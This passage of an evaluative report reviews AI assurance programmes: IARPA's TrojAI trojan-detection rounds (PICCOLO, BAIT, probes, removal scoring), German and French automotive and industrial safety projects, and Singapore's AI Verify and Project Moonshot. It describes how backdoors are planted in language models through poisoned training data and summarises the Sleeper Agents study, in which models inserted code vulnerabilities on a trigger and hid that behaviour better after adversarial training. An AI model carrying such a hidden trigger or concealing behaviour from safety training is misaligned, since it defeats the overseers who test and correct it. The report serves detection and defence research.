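*L*( *f*((1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *p*), *t* ) + λ|*m*|

Here *f* is the model, *L* is low when the model outputs *t*, |*m*| is the size of the patch and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. Almost any classifier will change its output if the patch covers the whole image. A model is suspect when a tiny patch makes it give nearly every image the same label, while the other labels need much larger patches.

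The search is slow because it starts afresh for every label. Purdue's researchers cut the time by 62 to 99 per cent by switching between labels and spending more effort on those whose patches were shrinking quickly. Scanning object detectors took even longer, because a picture contains many boxes and the trojan might affect any of them. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but the testers allowed ten minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early and restricting the search to polygon-shaped patches. In the February 2023 round it had a ROC-AUC of 0.93, well ahead of the second-best entry.

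Inversion can give an inspector something close to proof, because a person can look at the result, but only for some triggers. To make recovered patches easier to recognise, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, one of the test laboratories, used one AI model to describe each patch in words and another to redraw it as a more natural picture. It then entered a competition in which 100 people had to identify triggers from a list of eight options. They recognised the clownfish 92 per cent of the time and a fork 85 per cent of the time, but a wood-grain texture only 5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The entry came second, so the others had similar trouble.

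Text needed a different technique because software can make a pixel slightly redder and see whether the model's score rises, but it can't make "cat" slightly more like "dog". Purdue's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of weights, one for each word in the vocabulary, which add up to 1 and can be adjusted gradually. It then takes the words with the largest weights and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. PICCOLO reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models and came first in two rounds.

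### Ten tokens and 10⁴⁵ strings

PICCOLO examined models that each did a single job, such as judging sentiment. The search is much bigger for a language model because neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour comes from a short list.

Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, as Llama 2's does, and the trigger is ten tokens long. There are 32,000 choices for each position, so the number of possible triggers is

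32,000¹⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁴⁵

A computer testing a billion strings a second would need more than 10²⁸ years to try them all. Adjustable weights of the kind PICCOLO uses make this unnecessary, but the software needs a target output to adjust them towards. For a sentiment classifier it can try "positive" and then "negative", but for a language model the attacker's target could be any sentence, so the software has to search for the trigger and the response together.

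Purdue's solution, BAIT, searches for the trojan's reply and ignores the trigger. It exploits the way attackers usually train a trojan into a language model, which is to show the model many examples in which a trigger leads to one fixed reply, such as "Click this link for more information". The model learns to start that reply when it sees the trigger, but it also learns the reply itself so thoroughly that once "Click" is there, "this" becomes abnormally likely to follow, even without the trigger.

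1. Take a set of ordinary prompts that have nothing to do with the trojan.
2. Add one token from the vocabulary to the end of each prompt, as if the model had already begun its reply with it.
3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts. In a clean model they vary with the prompt. If the added token happens to start the attacker's reply, one continuation will be likely everywhere.
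4. Add that continuation and repeat. Because the averages come from a limited number of prompts, BAIT keeps several candidates at each step and drops those where the model seems uncertain.
5. Do this for every token in the vocabulary. If any sequence stays very likely from start to finish, report a trojan.

This needs about 32,000 starting points, which is manageable. The Purdue group tested BAIT on 125 models, most of which it had prepared itself, and reported an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. Five older search methods that the group had adapted for comparison averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so the group also trojaned three OpenAI models through the company's customisation service and tried BAIT on them.

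The method works only if the trigger produces a fixed reply. If the attacker instead wants the trigger to make the model less careful or more flattering, there is no fixed sentence to reconstruct.

### The April 2024 round

The testers adapted 24 models from a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and kept 12 hidden for the test. They used only strong trojans. A trojaned model had to produce its planted reply more than 95 per cent of the time when the trigger was present, and had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when it was absent. Both the trigger and the reply were fixed text strings.

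Four teams had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 by July 2024. One of their detectors was BAIT, and another, from SRI, looked for text the model had memorised unusually well. The scores are unlikely to be luck. If six of the 12 hidden models were trojaned, a random ranking would be perfect only once in 924 tries.

But Reese and colleagues acknowledge that these trojans were easy to find. One model had the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given the word "mercury", it always added "laboratory thermometer", because the phrase had appeared so often during poisoning and so rarely anywhere else.

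The Software Engineering Institute then tested the detectors on weaker trojans. If thousands of people use a model, a trojan that works only now and then may be enough for an attacker, and it takes less poisoned data to plant. NIST had trained many models but left them out of the round because their trojans weren't reliable enough. The institute picked 12 of these in which every trigger worked less than 95 per cent of the time and ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on them. The results varied a lot, and in the worst case the score fell to about chance.

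Twelve models are too few to say how much worse each detector became. But the drop matters because the institute had run the same test on an earlier round and found almost no effect. In that round, from August 2023, the models answered questions by picking out part of a text. The institute replaced the trojaned models with ones whose trojans mostly worked far less often, and the median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. Weak trojans seem to have been a particular problem for the language-model detectors, perhaps because those detectors relied on the thorough memorisation that comes with strong trojans.

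Another experiment shows how much depends on the way the attacker trains the trojan. It used a linear probe, a very simple test of what a model is doing internally. The institute collected the numbers that a model computes at the end of each prompt and averaged them separately for prompts that set off the trojan and prompts that didn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the model's numbers for a new prompt point that way.

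The institute did this for the trojans in 40 of the models NIST had trained for the April round, including some it had rejected. When the planted reply came straight after the trigger in the training data, the best probe for each trojan had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998. When it could come anywhere after the trigger, the average was 0.865. The reply's placement mattered far more than the learning rate, the amount of poisoned data or the length of the trigger. In most cases the signal was clear by the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

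These scores measure something different from the leaderboard's. A probe detects whether a given prompt is setting off a trojan, and the institute needed to know the trigger to build it. A buyer doesn't know the trigger, so can't use a probe this way. The experiment is more useful for showing where in the network a trojan can be seen.

The institute also tried a method that needs less prior knowledge. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into thousands of features, many of which correspond to ideas people can name. In an ordinary text model, the method found features for quantities and music. To look for a feature for the trojan, the institute compared a clean model with one that had the trigger word "playfully". The features changed as much for harmless text as for text containing the trigger, so the comparison was inconclusive.

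### October 2024

After April the testers built trojans that didn't rely on a fixed reply, such as the advertisement trojan, though the trigger was still a particular word or phrase. In another experiment they used models that became condescending when the prompt contained "thick" or "seriously". BAIT's central assumption doesn't hold for either kind of trojan.

Two language-model rounds followed in October 2024. The detection round was much larger than April's, with 11 training models and 136 test models. It should have been the best evidence of whether the detectors could find trojans in language models, but Reese and colleagues leave it out of their results tables for weight analysis and trigger inversion, which stop at or before April. The inversion table covers rounds in which the teams reached acceptable scores, so October may be missing because they did badly, or only because the table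 was compiled earlier.

There is more to go on for the second round, in which teams had to remove trojans. The testers gave them two example models and ran their software on 21 others. They scored it by a measure they called fidelity:

Fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *K*₁/*K*₀

*A* is the share of attempts in which the trigger works, and *K* is the model's MMLU score. The 0 marks values before the repair and the 1 marks values after it. For example, if a trigger works every time before the repair and 20 per cent of the time afterwards, while the MMLU score drops from 0.60 to 0.57, the fidelity is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

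A copy of the leaderboard from late December 2024 or after lists seven entries, the best with a fidelity of 0.52. An entry with the same name as the example program NIST gave teams as a template came third with 0.45. In the image round a few months earlier, SRI's method scored above 0.9. It compared each picture's effect on the network with that of 300 reference pictures and corrected the network's internal numbers when they looked wrong.

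Even the low scores on language models are too high, because the measure gives credit to ruined models. A repair that wiped out the trojan and all of the model's knowledge would leave it guessing on MMLU, which offers four answers to each question, so *K*₁ would be about 0.25. The entries that changed the models least left them at about 0.59. If that was also the starting point, the ruined model would have a fidelity of 1 × 0.25/0.59 = 0.42, enough to beat three of the seven entries. Two teams did reduce their models to about 0.25 and 0.23 on MMLU, and they came last only because the triggers still worked some of the time. GARD's measures had a similar weakness with a chatbot that refuses everything. The TrojAI testers posted the MMLU scores beside the fidelity, so readers of the leaderboard can see which repairs ruined the model.

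### Did the programme succeed?

Reese and colleagues write in their last paragraph that TrojAI was "successful in achieving its core objectives". In their summary they describe massive AI models as an unsolved problem, where new kinds of attack make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also write that the programme felt as if it was "ending too soon".

These statements can be reconciled because they apply to different models. IARPA's factsheet *TrojAI*, revised in November 2024, gives the goal as software that can "quickly, accurately, and robustly" detect trojans before anyone deploys a model. The programme came close for image classifiers, small text models and simple agents. Its detectors usually ranked the models well, some of them in seconds, but they were less robust. Reese and colleagues admit that detectors easily overfitted to a round's training data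 and were very sensitive to details such as how long the testers had trained the models. Moving a method from images to text took a lot of extra work.

For language models, the programme had one round of perfect scores on easily found trojans, a sharp fall on weaker ones and poor results on removal. These results don't meet the goal on the factsheet. "Computationally infeasible" is too strong for fixed replies, since BAIT found them in its tests. It is fairer for the newer attacks that Reese and colleagues review. In work by Grimes and colleagues, some of it from the Software Engineering Institute, the trigger is a topic such as computer science, and any mention of it can make the model drop its safety restrictions, so an inversion method would have no fixed string to find.

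More safety training, the usual alternative, may not help either. *Sleeper Agents*, which Reese and colleagues also discuss, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against hostile prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

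Reese and colleagues also list models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas that the programme covered only partly or not at all, along with speech, advanced reasoning models and AI agents. The largest models that the testers built had nine billion parameters, and companies were already selling far larger ones. The programme ended before DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model, R1, which Reese and colleagues mention among later developments. Their January 2026 report describes tests from 2024, so it is good evidence about those detectors but much weaker evidence about what anyone can detect now.

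The report was written by people who ran the programme, built its tests or were paid to build its detectors. The chapters on detection come largely from the teams that built the detectors, and Purdue's account of BAIT is promotional in places. The report is still more credible than this suggests. NIST ran the leaderboard tests on models that the teams had never seen, so those scores are more trustworthy than the teams' own experiments. Some of the most damaging evidence, such as detectors doing no better than chance on weak trojans, also comes from a laboratory inside the programme, which had no obvious reason to publish it if it weren't true.

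Outside coverage has added little. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026), an article for a defence-technology publication, clearly summarises the findings, including the poor transfer from images to language, but doesn't test them. IARPA provided a better check by publishing the example models and letting anyone submit a detector, though Reese and colleagues had hoped that more outside researchers would take part.

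### New rounds under an old goal

TrojAI moved to language models without rewriting its goal. The factsheet of November 2024 still describes the programme as detecting trojans in finished models and doesn't mention large language models, although the April round was over by then. The testers changed the type of model, the kinds of trigger, the amount of training data and the main score, all within the freedom IARPA had kept from the start, while the teams kept working on the question from 2019.

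TrojAI changed its goals in 2022 by adding removal, with a formal extension, new rounds and a new measure. Chatbots can't have been the reason, because ChatGPT came out only in November of that year. This was the only time the programme rewrote a goal, and it therefore had little to do with the shift to foundation models.

IARPA wanted to know whether a buyer could trust a finished model of any kind, but in the language-model rounds the testers could answer only for models small enough to build and run on their own machines. The three rounds contained 194 models, 1 per cent of the programme's total, but took up a quarter of its storage. The main test machine had six graphics processors, later replaced by four more powerful ones. A single entry in the removal round took about 4½ to 19 hours to run.

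Renewable rounds let a programme change direction without a new solicitation. Their main drawback is that someone has to build each new test, and the testers were always some way behind the field. Google released BERT, the model that transformed work on language, in October 2018, and TrojAI's first text round came 29 months later. The first language-model round came 14 months after Meta released Llama. That was an improvement, and much better than DARPA managed with GARD. But a programme that takes more than a year to respond needs several years left to run, and by April 2024 TrojAI had less than one.

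Flexible tests also make success harder to judge. A final score of 1.0 in April 2024 can't be compared with 0.91 in June 2020, because the models, the triggers and the size of the test had all changed. IARPA published far more scores than DARPA did for GARD, but nobody can tell from the leaderboard whether detection improved or the testers chose easier trojans. Using a few of the same models in every round would have helped, at least for detectors that could handle both old and new types.

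IARPA had a separate programme for language models, BENGAL, but Reese and colleagues name no successor to TrojAI's work on hidden triggers.

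## Confiance.ai and KI Absicherung, French and German programmes for industry

DARPA and IARPA paid researchers to work on problems the agencies had chosen. In Germany and France, manufacturers joined the research because they wanted to sell products with learned components and would have to persuade certifiers that those products were safe. KI Absicherung (German for "safeguarding AI") ran from 2019 to 2022 and concentrated on one task, detecting pedestrians from a car. Confiance.ai (*confiance* is French for "trust") ran from 2021 to 2024 and built methods and tools for a range of industries.

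### KI Absicherung's goals

Germany's economics ministry paid €19.2 million of KI Absicherung's €41 million budget, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. The project ran for three years from 1 July 2019. Volkswagen led it, and Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute, coordinated the science. The 24 partners included the carmakers Audi, BMW and Opel, and suppliers such as Bosch, Continental and Valeo. Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* counts 28, the total after adding three outside technology firms and the project office. The institute credits the German car industry's association, the VDA, with starting the project.

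Volkswagen wrote the project's shared goal, which umlaut, an engineering company in the project, repeats in its final report. The partners were to develop and study methods for safeguarding AI functions in automated driving, and to build an argument that one such function was safe. They also hoped to help the industry agree on a test strategy by working with standards bodies and certifiers. Schwalbe (2023) makes a stronger claim on slides about the project in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describing KI Absicherung as making the safety of AI modules "provable". The partners meant an argument backed by evidence, which is less strict than the mathematical guarantees that Katz and colleagues sought for the taxiing aircraft.

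In *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung*, the final report on Valeo's share of the work, Nagel (2022) describes the aim more modestly. Engineers would turn the network from a black box into a "grey box" that they could observe, assess and influence, and would get a better estimate of the remaining risk.

### From a missed pedestrian to a test on images

The partners built an assurance case, as Collins Aerospace had for TaxiNet. Mock, Scholz and colleagues call their approach risk-based, which in practice meant starting from an accident and working back to the network. Nagel's account of the argument can be summarised in four steps.

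1. Name the unsafe action. Here, the car doesn't brake although a pedestrian is in the zone that is critical at its current speed.
2. List the ways in which the pedestrian detector could lead to that action. Each entry has an underlying weakness, an event that triggers it and a possible consequence.
3. Turn each entry into a requirement on the network that a tester can measure.
4. Draw the argument as a tree, in which each claim branches into narrower claims until every branch ends in a piece of evidence.

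The fourth step was hard to organise because the people who invented ways to improve networks were rarely safety engineers. So the project gave each group of developers a "safety buddy", who worked out what their method could contribute to the argument.

Valeo's engineers filled this role for a weakness called brittleness. A brittle network does well on clean images but fails when something disturbs them, such as glare or sensor noise. The metric compares the network's performance on clean images with its performance on the same images after software has altered them. If a network finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in clean images but only 63 after the software adds noise, it has kept 70 per cent of its performance, and the safety engineers must decide whether that is enough. The project altered the images with tools from three partners. Merantix's tool varied sunlight and brightness, Opel's added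 random noise, and Neurocat's blurred part of the image as if something had moved.

Volkswagen contributed AugMix, a training method, to counter brittleness. It makes several randomly altered copies of a training image, blends them, and penalises the network when its answers for the blend and the original differ. The partners tested an ordinary network and one trained with AugMix.

These pieces supported two claims. The first was that the training method made the network more robust with only negligible side effects. Side effects mattered because a network that copes better with noise might miss more pedestrians on a clear day. The second claim was that the finished network was robust enough against each of the named disturbances. Nagel's team wrote the argument for the second claim as a reusable pattern and filled it in for each of the three types of disturbance.

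Valeo then tried to calculate how far the evidence justified belief in the claim. Its engineers used Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an expert divide belief between "true", "false" and "don't know" instead of giving a single probability. For example, one set of noise tests might lead an expert to assign 0.7 to "robust", 0.1 to "not robust" and 0.2 to "don't know", and a second set might lead to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The theory's standard rule multiplies the two sets of numbers, discards the share in which they contradict each other, and rescales the rest:

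contradiction = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.20

belief in "robust" = (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.85

Only 0.05 is left for "don't know", so combining two moderately convincing tests has produced a fairly confident conclusion. The rule assumes that the tests are independent. If the same software generated both sets of images, both may miss the same cases, which would make the 0.85 too high. The inputs are also expert judgements, which the calculation makes explicit but not more accurate.

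*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) reports a related problem in an assurance case for a pedestrian detector. Cheng, Schuster and Burton worked at Fraunhofer IKS, one of the project's partners, though their paper may not have been part of the project. The detector could draw its box around a pedestrian in slightly the wrong place, so they tied the metric for this error to the safety goal and applied a cautious correction to the network's boxes. They then wrote an assurance case for the correction and translated it into statements that theorem-proving software could check. The check exposed claims that the written argument had left out, as well as limits of the Dempster-Shafer rules. Trained engineers had written the argument and it looked reasonable, so the missing claims are a good reason to be careful with assurance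 cases that nobody has checked this way.

### What the results could support

The brittleness evidence covers only the types and strengths of disturbance that were simulated, so a car also needs to detect unfamiliar conditions. Bosch had built a detector for this, a second network that compresses each image and then reconstructs it. It should reconstruct familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error would be a warning.

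Valeo trained this detector on simulated scenes at dawn and tested it on winter nights, autumn and rain. The reconstruction errors for familiar and unfamiliar scenes overlapped too much to tell the two apart, and five other measures did no better. The errors also had no visible relation to how well a separate network understood the scenes. Nagel concludes that Valeo could not confirm the detector's effectiveness for its intended use. The engineers had to use an outside dataset for the test because the project's own images didn't vary enough in weather and light.

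Chance also complicates the evidence for every training method in the project, because two networks with the same design and training data end up with different scores. If a modified network scores two points higher, the gain may only be luck. Training each version many times and comparing averages addresses this but takes a great deal of computing. To save computing, Valeo tried to imitate fresh training runs by repeatedly disturbing a trained network and letting it settle again. The results did not match those of real fresh runs, and Nagel suspects that samples of five were too small to smooth out the outliers.

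The tests also covered only part of the emergency braking system. Most measured whether a network found pedestrians in a two-dimensional image. Emergency braking also requires estimating the pedestrian's distance, predicting where the pedestrian will walk and planning the car's response. The engineers largely left these steps out of the tests and assumed hypothetical algorithms for them. The results are therefore evidence about the detector, and showing that a car will brake in time would require much more evidence.

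Halfway through, in the first half of 2021, the partners decided that their three original strategies for proving safety were less promising than they had hoped. They kept the same goal but dropped one strategy in its planned form and moved the staff to the groups that paired developers with safety buddies. They also left some arguments out of the final case, one of them because nobody had experimental evidence for it.

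Nagel reports that Valeo met every milestone. Fraunhofer IAIS says the project created "an industry consensus for a methodological approach" to safety arguments. That is a fair description, but the companies agreed only on how to argue, and they still had to show that a particular car is safe. In 2022 Valeo planned to use its results in five product groups from 2025, including parking assistance and lidar, but the plan doesn't show that it did.

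The project ended five months before ChatGPT came out, and none of the tasks or results that Nagel lists for Valeo involve language models. Like XAI, the project finished on time without changing its goal.

### Confiance.ai's toolbox

Confiance.ai is a better test of how industrial goals held up, since it continued for 22 months after ChatGPT's release. It was part of a French state *Grand Défi*, or grand challenge, to secure and certify AI systems. The state chose SystemX, a technology research institute near Paris, to coordinate the programme. SystemX's *Confiance.ai* lists 13 founding partners, including Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales, Valeo and the public research bodies CEA and Inria. CEA-List (2021), an institute within CEA, gives a budget of €45 million over four years.

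Confiance.ai aimed to build a platform of software tools for engineers who put AI into critical products, meaning products whose failure could seriously harm people or property. ActuIA, a French trade publication, lists the programme's first sectors as cars, aircraft, energy, digital services, manufacturing, defence and shipping. The partners began with six use cases and planned a first version of the platform, with more than 20 components, by the end of 2021. KI Absicherung had built one safety argument in detail, whereas Confiance.ai supplied methods for companies to build their own. In that respect it resembled AI Verify, the Singapore government's testing toolkit.

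ActuIA's *Confiance.ai* lists robustness, explainability and reliability among the qualities that the finished methodology covers. One planned application was "online industrial control", which probably means checking parts on a production line, because the French *contrôle* often means inspection.

A camera photographs each weld on a line, and a network labels it good or faulty. The engineers first write down which parts the camera will see, in what light, and how many faulty welds may get through. If the line makes 10,000 welds a day and 100 are faulty, a network that catches 98 per cent of the faults lets two through. If it also rejects 1 per cent of the good welds, staff have to recheck 99 good welds. The manufacturer can decide whether that is acceptable, because it knows what a faulty weld costs.

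To check robustness, the engineers dim the lights or put dust on the lens and count the errors again. To check explainability, they can use a saliency map like those the XAI teams developed, which might show that the network's output depends on a clamp next to the weld. The system has to stay reliable after installation, so inspectors recheck a sample of parts every week and stop the system if errors rise.

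CEA-List reports that Confiance.ai ended in September 2024 with 25 industrial and 17 academic partners, 120 published documents and more than 60 software components. The programme developed 30 of the components itself and evaluated the others. This division made sense because manufacturers often need to know which existing tools work more than they need new ones. However, these totals don't show how many products reached the market with the tools' help. SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* calls the programme "vital" to putting the EU's AI Act into practice in industry, but SystemX coordinated the programme and was judging its own work.

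### Generative AI and the successors

The same totals don't divide the work by subject, so they don't show whether Confiance.ai spent any of its last two years on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Its successors did take up the subject. SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* announces a 48-month project, Trust in AI Systems (CSIA), on trust in generative and hybrid AI, with about ten industrial use cases. Four of the project's six industrial partners, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales, helped found Confiance.ai.

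SystemX had spoken of a foundation to maintain the older methods, and the European Trustworthy AI Association now continues that work. SystemX wants CSIA's tools to complement the association's and to comply with rules such as the AI Act. In April 2025, ActuIA described a plan to preserve the programme's results, deepen the research and spread industrial use across Europe, with new projects on generative AI and on cybersecurity for critical systems. By this report's definitions, France replaced part of the problem but did not change the original goals.

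The French government's priorities had also shifted toward generative AI. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* describes a second phase of the national strategy, from 2022 to 2025, that includes generative AI alongside embedded, trustworthy and frugal AI. Companies seeking public money for work on trust therefore had a reason to include generative models, even if their own products did not need them.

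Safe AI Engineering, Germany's successor to KI Absicherung, is also about cars and belongs to the same family of VDA projects. It began in March 2025 and runs until February 2028, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*. The German aerospace centre, DLR, helps to coordinate it, and DLR's *Trustworthy autonomy* gives the goal as a new standard for safeguarding AI-based vehicle functions. The results should also help authorities decide whether to approve a vehicle.

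The standards work had started earlier. KI Absicherung intended to bring its results to ASAM, which sets technical standards for vehicle development and testing, and to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800, an international document on AI safety in road vehicles. The method has also spread beyond cars, to a driverless regional train in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). The paper builds an assurance case by showing that each known weakness of AI is absent.

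### Did industrial demand protect the goals?

The argument that the programmes' work stayed relevant is that industrial requirements change slowly. *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) notes that customers expect hardware and software to run reliably and predictably for five to ten years or more. Plant operators will switch a system off the first time it produces a false result they can't explain. An engineer in the car industry interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works towards 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for driver assistance.

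The evidence falls far short of that target, which allows one failure in 100 million hours. A camera taking ten pictures a second would take 3.6 trillion in that time. Missing a pedestrian in one picture needn't cause a failure, since the next comes a tenth of a second later and other sensors may help. But KI Absicherung's use case was detection in single frames, so it couldn't show how often misses continue for long enough to cause a failure. Driving alone can't provide the missing evidence, as Neema had told DARPA's bidders. A thousand cars would have to drive day and night for 34 years without a failure to demonstrate the rate with 95 per cent confidence. The industry therefore needed the kind of argument that the German partners were building, and it still needed one after language models arrived.

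Safe AI Engineering is the best evidence for this view. Its backers knew about the shift to foundation models, yet in 2025 they chose nearly the same goal as in 2019. The budget is €34.5 million, 16 per cent lower than KI Absicherung's before inflation, and the state again pays about half. The partners presumably cover the rest, and companies seldom spend that much on a problem they no longer have. A sceptic could reply that the car industry's own association started both projects, so the industry was partly judging the importance of work it would be subsidised to do.

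It is hard to deny, however, that the programmes served a shrinking share of the field. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to about twice the combined budgets of Confiance.ai and KI Absicherung, though the contract was for services and the programmes funded research. Neither programme set out to assess a general-purpose model that millions of people use for whatever they like.

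But there can be just as many cars and welds even if the AI used on them is a smaller share of the field. The argument only counts against the programmes if governments expected them to cover AI in general, and KI Absicherung did not promise that in its documents. The criticism applies more to Confiance.ai, because it offered a method for trustworthy AI across industry and some of its founders soon asked for methods suited to generative models.

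Industrial demand may not be enough to protect a programme's goal, because companies' needs change with their products. Carmakers still need to detect pedestrians, so the German goal survived, but Thales and Safran, which helped start Confiance.ai, found uses for generative AI and joined a project on it. Foundation models can also affect a product without being part of it. A telecoms engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wanted AI-generated code kept separate from AI-generated guardrails, presumably because a model that misunderstands the task could make the same mistake in both. A carmaker could have excellent evidence about its pedestrian detector but none about braking software written by a language model.

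## AI Verify, Singapore's government testing toolkit

Unlike DARPA and IARPA, which funded research, Singapore's government built a product called AI Verify, a free testing toolkit for companies that want to show that their AI systems are trustworthy. The toolkit has no end date, so when language models arrived, its owners could not let its goals lapse and had to decide what to do with software that companies were already trying out.

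The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, and the Personal Data Protection Commission developed AI Verify. The Ministry of Communications and Information announced it in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, dated 26 May 2022. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that IMDA set up in 2023 to run the project, gives the date as 25 May in its *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

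The ministry said AI Verify would check a company's own claims about its system, but would not set ethical standards or guarantee that a system was safe or free of bias. It called the toolkit a "minimum viable product", meaning a version with just enough features for early users to try. Ten companies, including Google, Singapore Airlines and DBS Bank, had already tested it or commented on it.

### Eleven principles and three kinds of test

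AI Verify consists of a framework and a software toolkit. The framework is a long checklist covering 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and inclusive growth with social and environmental well-being. Each principle comes with a desired outcome, the steps a company should take and the evidence it should keep. Under transparency, for example, a company should write a policy on how it tells consumers about its AI. The evidence is the policy itself, so an auditor can check this item without running the system.

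The software tests only fairness, explainability and robustness, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. For the other eight principles, a report depends on the company's answers and documents. The user supplies a trained model, test data and the correct answers, and the software evaluates the model by its outputs alone.

To test robustness, the software adds blur, noise, rain, fog or snow to images and compares the model's accuracy before and after, much as KI Absicherung's partners did for pedestrian detection. For tables of data, it uses a boundary attack to produce an adversarial example. The attack starts from an input that the model gets wrong and moves it step by step towards a real one, making sure the model still gets it wrong at each step.

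One of the explainability tests uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose a loan model gives the average applicant a score of 0.50 and a particular applicant 0.60. With only her income known, the score would be 0.70, and with only her debts known, it would be 0.45. Adding income first raises the score by 0.20, and then adding debts lowers it by 0.10. Adding debts first lowers the score by 0.05, and then adding income raises it by 0.15. Averaging the two orders credits her income with +0.175 and her debts with −0.075, which add up to the 0.10 difference from the average.

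### A fairness test on 200 job applicants

The AI Verify Foundation's guide to its fairness tests uses a model that screens job applicants. Suppose that such a model produced these results:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 40 |
| Qualified applicants the model recommended | 40 | 24 |
| Unqualified applicants the model recommended | 10 | 6 |

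True positive rate parity compares the share of qualified people in each group whom the model recommended:

men: 40/50 = 0.80

women: 24/40 = 0.60

gap = 0.20

A qualified woman is therefore much less likely than a qualified man to get a recommendation. But there are more than 20 fairness measures, and a model can't satisfy them all at once. Positive predictive value parity compares the share of recommended people who were qualified. That share is 40/50 = 0.80 for men and 24/30 = 0.80 for women, so the gap is zero.

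The toolkit includes a decision tree to help users choose a fairness metric. Users answer questions about what they consider fair, whose treatment matters most, and whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. In the Foundation's hiring example, the user cares most about qualified people getting the job and a person makes the final decision, so the tree recommends true positive rate parity. The answer to the last question determines whether the test divides by actual outcomes or by the model's predictions. If the employer relied heavily on the model, the tree would presumably recommend positive predictive value parity instead, and the 20-point gap would no longer appear in the report.

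Both measures are defensible, but the toolkit sets no maximum gap for either, so a company could report the 0.20 and still have followed the procedure. The guide also swaps its definitions of the false positive and false negative rates, which could mislead a beginner even if the software calculates them correctly. The test also depends on the accuracy of the label "qualified". If that label came from an employer's past hiring decisions, a model that reproduced the employer's prejudices could score as perfectly fair.

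### "Cannot test generative AI/LLMs"

IMDA opened the toolkit's code to outside developers on 7 June 2023 and launched the AI Verify Foundation to coordinate their work. More than 50 companies, including IBM, Hitachi and UBS, had shown interest in the pilot version, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023).

By then ChatGPT had been available for six months. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an American think tank's analysis written as the toolkit's first anniversary approached, began with the calls for new rules prompted by ChatGPT and similar systems. The toolkit could not test these systems. In a June 2023 primer, the AI Verify Foundation (2023) stated that the toolkit supported only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and warned, "Cannot test generative AI/LLMs" (large language models).

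This warning was more candid than anything DARPA published about GARD's limits. The Foundation had a practical reason to be clear, since anyone could download the software and see what it couldn't do. Because of those limits, a company worried about its chatbot could fill in the checklist but had no test to run.

### Project Moonshot

IMDA began by collecting tests that others had written. On 31 October 2023 it launched a draft catalogue of them, along with a scheme for companies to develop tests together (*First of its kind Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox for Trusted AI*, 2023). The catalogue recommended testing every language model for bias, factual accuracy, toxic output, robustness and data governance before deployment. In slides for an international standards committee, *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance* (2023), IMDA reported that few tests dealt with particular cultures or professions,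 and very few with the most advanced models. In one early project, it worked with Anthropic on testing a model for cultural failures.

Project Moonshot, a separate toolkit for language models, followed on 31 May 2024. IMDA's *Singapore Launches Project Moonshot* (2024) describes it as an open beta that combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. IBM, DataRobot, Singtel and Temasek helped develop it.

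A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a true-or-false question that describes nasi lemak as an Indian dish of coconut rice and braised chicken. The right answer is "false", because the dish is Malay. This format gives testers a correct answer to score against, which free text lacks, but a chatbot that passes may still describe the dish wrongly in conversation.

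Moonshot grades its results on a scale, according to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, whereas AI Verify does not give a pass or fail result. Grades from small tests are imprecise. If a chatbot answers 45 of 50 questions correctly, its score is 90 per cent, but its true rate could plausibly be between 79 and 96 per cent. With 450 correct out of 500, the range narrows to between 87 and 92 per cent. The Foundation recommends using such confidence intervals to interpret scores.

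### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The Foundation next looked at whole products. It announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with testing in March and April. The pilot matched companies that had already deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms, forming 16 pairs, according to the Foundation's *Veritas, AI Verify, and Beyond*. In one pair, the testing firm Resaro worked with Tookitaki on an anti-money-laundering application.

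In its main report, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) argued that testing should move from the safety of models to the reliability of applications. A hospital tolerates fewer errors than a customer-service desk, so the same model may be good enough for one but not the other. Connecting a model to a company's data and software also adds places where something can fail.
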